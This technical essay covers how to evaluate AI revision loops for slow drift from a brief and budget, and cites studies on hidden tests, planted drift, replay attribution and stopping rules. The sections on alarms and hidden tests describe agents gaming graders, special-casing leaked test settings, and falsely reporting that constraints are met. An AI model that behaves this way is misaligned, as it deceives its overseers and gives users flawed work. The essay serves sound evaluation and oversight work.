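Suppose the agent moves $3,000 from participant payments to equipment in every round. Each transfer is less than 1% of the budget, so a step check with a 10% limit would never flag one. The total reaches $39,000 after 13 rounds and crosses the line in round 14.

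### Save every version and keep some checks outside the loop

The evaluator should store the brief and original budget where the agent can't edit them, and save every version with its score, comments and model settings. Each comment must stay attached to the version it describes. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave models correct Python programs and a failure report from an earlier, faulty version. A 14-billion-parameter model broke 34 of 135 correct programs when given the outdated report, and 4 when the report described the current program.

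Comparing each version with both the original and the previous version is more useful than either comparison alone. *SkillEvo* (2026), a system that revises an agent's stored skills, uses the comparison with the original to find lost facts and the comparison with the previous version to find new errors. The latter also shows which recent changes a repair should keep.

A test has to count any output that its checker can't read as a failure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote the instructions of a model that rated code. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the model stopped giving readable ratings. The software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time, which happened to be closer to the human ratings on average, so the loop kept the empty guide.

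A higher rating from the scoring model is weak evidence that the proposal has improved. In *HLER* (2026), a system that writes economics papers, the average score from a model reviewer rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10 over several revisions. Clarity rose by 2.1 points, but novelty by only 0.3. *LLM-REVal* (2025) also found that model reviewers gave papers higher scores after they were revised in response to model reviews. Neither result shows whether an independent reader would think the papers had improved.

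The hidden test should therefore use a different source of judgment. Experienced grant reviewers could rate the first and last versions without knowing which is which, and a fresh judge could compare each version with the brief. The agent and the scoring model receive neither result.

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three models repeatedly revise GPU programs to make them faster, then ran each final program once in a hidden setting that the loop had never scored. Of 53 programs that had become faster in the scored settings, 16 failed to carry the gain over to the hidden one. Two of the 16 failed for a harmless reason, because the hardware was already near its limit in the hidden setting. A failed hidden test is therefore a reason to look at the work, but it isn't always proof of drift.

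### Three comparison groups

A final proposal that breaks a constraint doesn't show that revision caused the problem. The evaluator needs three other groups, all working from the same briefs:

| Group | What the agent does | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Writes one proposal and stops | Faults that were there before any revision |
| Neutral turns | Revises 20 times, with neutral text in place of the comments | Damage from extra turns and extra text |
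| Independent drafts | Writes separate proposals at the same total cost, and the scoring model picks the best | Effects of more computing or of picking high scores |

The neutral text should be as long as the comments it replaces. When Gao and colleagues replaced the outdated failure reports with neutral text of the same length, the larger model still broke 17 of the 135 correct programs. Some of the damage from the outdated reports may therefore have come from having more text to respond to.

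To match compute, the evaluator can count every token the models generate. If a draft takes 4,000 tokens and a set of comments takes 1,000, 20 rounds use 100,000 tokens. That is enough for 25 more drafts if the scoring model returns only a number for each.

Revision may do better or worse than independent attempts that use the same amount of compute. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested small models on mathematics problems and found no method that reliably beat asking the question several times and taking the most common answer. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine scored 3.6 and 6.3 points lower on two sets of problems with equal compute. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that independent attempts did better on competition mathematics, but *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite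 when both approaches have the same token budget. Grant proposals have no single correct answer to vote on, so results from mathematics are only a rough guide.

The evaluator should also confirm that the loop revised something, because a loop that never revises would appear free of drift. One method in Mirzaei's study retries only when the model judges its answer to be wrong. The smallest model approved every first answer, so it never retried.

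### What 60 clean chains can show

The chain is the unit of analysis because each revision builds on the one before. If round 3 removes the privacy rule and nobody restores it, that version and the next 17 all break the rule, but together they count as one failure, not 18.

If an evaluator runs 60 independent chains and none crosses a failure threshold, the loop could still fail in about one chain in 20. At a true failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which equals 5% when p is 4.9%. The rule of three approximates this rate by dividing 3 by the number of chains.

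Counting all 1,200 revisions as separate trials would give a bound of 0.25%. At best, this bounds the risk per revision, and it assumes that revisions in the same chain fail independently. Gao and colleagues found no failures across 30 tasks, which gave a bound of 9.5%. They note that counting 1,877 revisions separately would have given 0.16%.

Sixty chains may amount to fewer than 60 independent trials. If the evaluator runs five chains on each of 12 briefs, and the brief largely determines whether the loop fails, the effective number of trials is closer to 12 and the bound rises to about 22%. Using 60 different briefs is better.

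Ordinary error bars don't help when a test finds no failures, because the usual formula estimates the spread from the observed failures and so gives a margin of zero. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which don't have this problem.

Ruling out rarer failures takes many more chains. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence takes 299 clean trials. A loop with that failure rate would pass a 60-chain test 55% of the time.

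A more demanding test can provide as much evidence as a larger one with fewer runs. Kaur compares a test that unsafe systems fail 90% of the time and safe ones 10% with a test that unsafe systems fail 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%. One clean run of the first test gives as much evidence that a system is safe as about 4,400 clean runs of the second. For the grant loop, the evaluator could use a scoring model that rewards ambitious studies, which puts direct pressure on the budget. However, the crossing rate under that pressure would not be the rate in ordinary use.

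### Plant drift to test the detector

A test should plant known changes in some of the chains. Otherwise, when a detector reports no drift, the evaluator can't tell whether there was none or the detector missed it. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) inserts artificial drift at random points in real data streams and repeats the process many times. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) plants both strong and weak versions of each kind of drift to find where detection starts to fail.

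For the grant loop, the planted changes might be:

| Kind of change | What happens | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | $3,000 moves to equipment every round | Alarm in round 14 |
| Sudden | Round 9 adds phone tracking | Alarm in round 9 |
| Reversed | $50,000 moves in round 6 and returns in round 10 | Alarm in round 6, withdrawn in round 10 |
| Near miss | $2,000 moves every round, for a total of $40,000 | No alarm |
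| Requested | In round 8 the researcher adds a second site and raises the budget to $500,000 | No alarm, and the new limits apply |

The requested change is probably the hardest case, because it alters much more of the proposal than the slow drift does. A detector that measures only the amount of change would flag the requested change as drift and miss the slow drift.

The evaluator can either edit the saved versions of a finished revision chain or plant a change in one version and let the agent continue revising. The second method is more realistic, but the agent may undo the change or build on it, so the evaluator has to recheck the limits in every later version. Planted changes may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so the test would be fairer if it included real cases from earlier runs in which the agent crossed a limit.

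The results should include missed crossings, detection delay and false alarms. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as correct if it comes within a set time after drift begins, as false if it comes outside that window, and as repeated if the detector has already caught the same drift. In a revision chain, the start of slow drift could be the round where it begins or the round where it crosses the line. These are rounds 1 and 14 in the example, so the evaluator should decide in advance how to count an early warning in round 10.

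Average delay can be misleading without the number of misses, because the average may include only the crossings the detector caught. A detector that catches half the crossings after one round and misses the rest would then have an average delay of one round.

Wahi also uses canary cases, which no honest agent can pass. A canary brief might require paying 200 participants $300 each while capping total participant payments at $40,000. Since the payments come to $60,000, a report that the proposal meets every constraint must be wrong.

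### Replay the chain to find the responsible revision

When a revision exceeds the limit, an earlier revision may be the cause. For example, a plan might drop from 200 participants to 120 in round 14 because the agent added expensive sleep-lab recordings in round 6, leaving too little money for 200 participants.

If every version is saved, the evaluator can test whether a single revision caused the drift by restarting the loop from different versions. If 3 of 20 runs restarted from version 5 exceed the drift limit, but 17 of 20 restarted from version 6 do, then the revision that produced version 6 raised the risk from about 15% to about 85%. If the rate rises a little with each version, no single revision is responsible.

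*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses a similar method and blames the last step at which trying again still changes the outcome. This can fail when two steps cause the damage together. The budget might cover the recordings or a later pay rise, but not both, so undoing either would make that step look fully responsible. Shah handles this by averaging each step's effect over different combinations of steps. On an artificial problem with two equal causes, the causes scored 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step scored almost zero. Shah has tested the method only on artificial problems.

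Some failed runs succeed by chance when restarted, so a test of repairs needs a control. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had models replace one action in failed runs of an office-work agent. To score the repairs, they took the success rate with the new action and subtracted the rate for runs restarted from the same point with the original action. When a strong model had to repair the last step instead of choosing which step to repair, its score fell by 17.1 points.

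Canale and Soulis also found that explaining a failure and preventing one are different skills. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing failed runs afterward but the weakest of five at supervising runs as they happened. An evaluator shouldn't choose a live monitor based on how well it explains failures.

The saved state must also reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 of 24 when 20% did, because the saved files omitted the position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original. A commercial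 model may not reproduce its outputs exactly, in which case the evaluator needs to compare crossing rates over many unedited reruns.

### When to stop, and which version to keep

The evaluator can let every chain run for 20 rounds and apply different stopping rules to the saved versions afterward. This compares the rules on the same drafts, so random differences between runs can't favor one of them.

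*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested a stopping rule on a loop that answers questions from several documents. The rule stops the loop when the draft's embedding has barely changed for two rounds in a row. This used 38% fewer tokens than running all six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality.

But a chain can stop changing after it has drifted from the brief. If the agent cuts the study to 80 participants in round 3 and then makes almost no further changes, the distance between versions falls to almost zero and the loop stops. This rule is a step check, so it can't show whether the plan still meets the brief.

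In Shrivastava's experiment, the best practical rule was to keep the first draft, which scored 0.700, compared with 0.670 after six rounds. Choosing each chain's highest-scoring round in hindsight gave 0.785. Part of that gain is probably noise, because the highest of six noisy scores is usually above average even if all six drafts are equally good. The answers were short, so revision had little room to help.

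Whether another round helps depends on how good the current versions are. Gao and colleagues let α be the chance that a revision fixes a faulty version, β the chance that it breaks a correct one, and q the share of versions that are correct now. The expected change in that share is:

(1 − q)α − qβ

Another round therefore breaks more versions than it fixes when q is above α/(α + β). If revisions fix 30% of faulty versions and break 10% of correct ones, the loop should stop once more than 75% are correct. In their coding loop, 82.0% of programs were correct after one revision and 67.3% after two. By the third revision, 16% of chains had produced a correct program and then replaced it with a faulty one.

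Keeping the last version that passed every check prevents some of these losses. With this safeguard, a 7-billion-parameter model preserved all 135 correct programs, compared with 122 without it, but repaired fewer faulty programs, 93 of 135 instead of 100. The losses without the safeguard came from only 3 of the 27 tasks, so the benefit could be due to chance.

For the grant loop, a sensible rule is to return the highest-rated version that meets every constraint. The evaluator should use the hidden test only after that choice, because choosing a version by its hidden score would make that score another target.

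### What happens when the loop sees the alarm

Sending an alarm back to the agent gives it something new to satisfy. If the alarm is for too few participants, the agent might write "200 participants" in the plan's summary while the budget still pays for 120. Wahi's system sends rejected changes back to the model with the reasons, and Wahi acknowledges that this can lead the model to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task.

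Gallego found direct evidence of this risk. The instructions for three tasks accidentally revealed the hidden settings, and in four cases models wrote special code for those settings. All four cases disappeared when Gallego removed the information and reran the tasks. One program had run at 2.31 times the starting version's speed in the hidden setting, but its replacement in the rerun ran at 0.68 times that version's speed.

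Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something about a hidden test. Gallego shows that a loop given k such answers about N test cases can inflate its score by at most an amount roughly proportional to √(k/N). This maximum would double with four times as many answers and halve with four times as many test cases.

It is fairly safe to show the agent a check that measures the requirement itself, such as adding up the itemized costs. A check that looks for a symptom, such as a suspicious phrase, is easier to evade. To detect evasion, the evaluator can send alarms to the agent in half the chains and only record them in the rest. If feedback reduces alarms but not the crossings that the hidden test finds, the agent has probably learned to avoid the alarm.

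Regularly replacing hidden checks limits how much the loop can learn about any one of them. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) recommends scoring an optimized prompt on a schedule, using new test cases that share no named people, places or organizations with the old ones. Rotating through a short, predictable list would not help much, because an agent could prepare for every item. It would be harder to prepare for a check that recalculates randomly chosen costs from their unit prices.

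New checks may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so the score might change for reasons unrelated to the loop. Running both sets of checks on the same saved versions would measure the difference in difficulty.

### Undoing drift with occasional trusted checks

Suppose each revision of a proposal lowers its quality by half a point, and the user will accept a loss of at most 5 points. After 20 revisions, the proposal has lost 10 points. If a trusted reviewer restores the lost material after every fifth revision, the loss never exceeds 2.5 points.

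*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* gives a mathematical version of this idea for text that a model writes one token at a time. A perfect checker, which corrects errors along the way and never adds any, can't increase the accumulated drift and will usually reduce it. According to the paper, checks should work well for code, where many errors are visible close to where they occur, but not for poetry, where quality depends on words the model hasn't written yet.

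The result applies to revision loops only by analogy, and its pessimistic half applies less well. A grant reviewer sees the complete proposal and so can find a mismatch between the objective and the study design, though this takes more work than finding an addition error. A program could check the arithmetic every round, and a person could compare the whole plan with the brief every five rounds.

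The reviewer has to compare each version with the original, because comparing version 10 with version 5 is just a step check with longer steps. The federal rule restarts its count from the last approved budget, but there the agency has knowingly accepted that budget as the new starting point.

The reviewer should restore only what the proposal has lost, because reverting to the first version would throw away useful work. The agent may then make the same change again if the scoring model still rewards it, so the evaluator should record how often each constraint needs repair. The evaluator should also count a chain as having broken a constraint even if a reviewer later fixed it.
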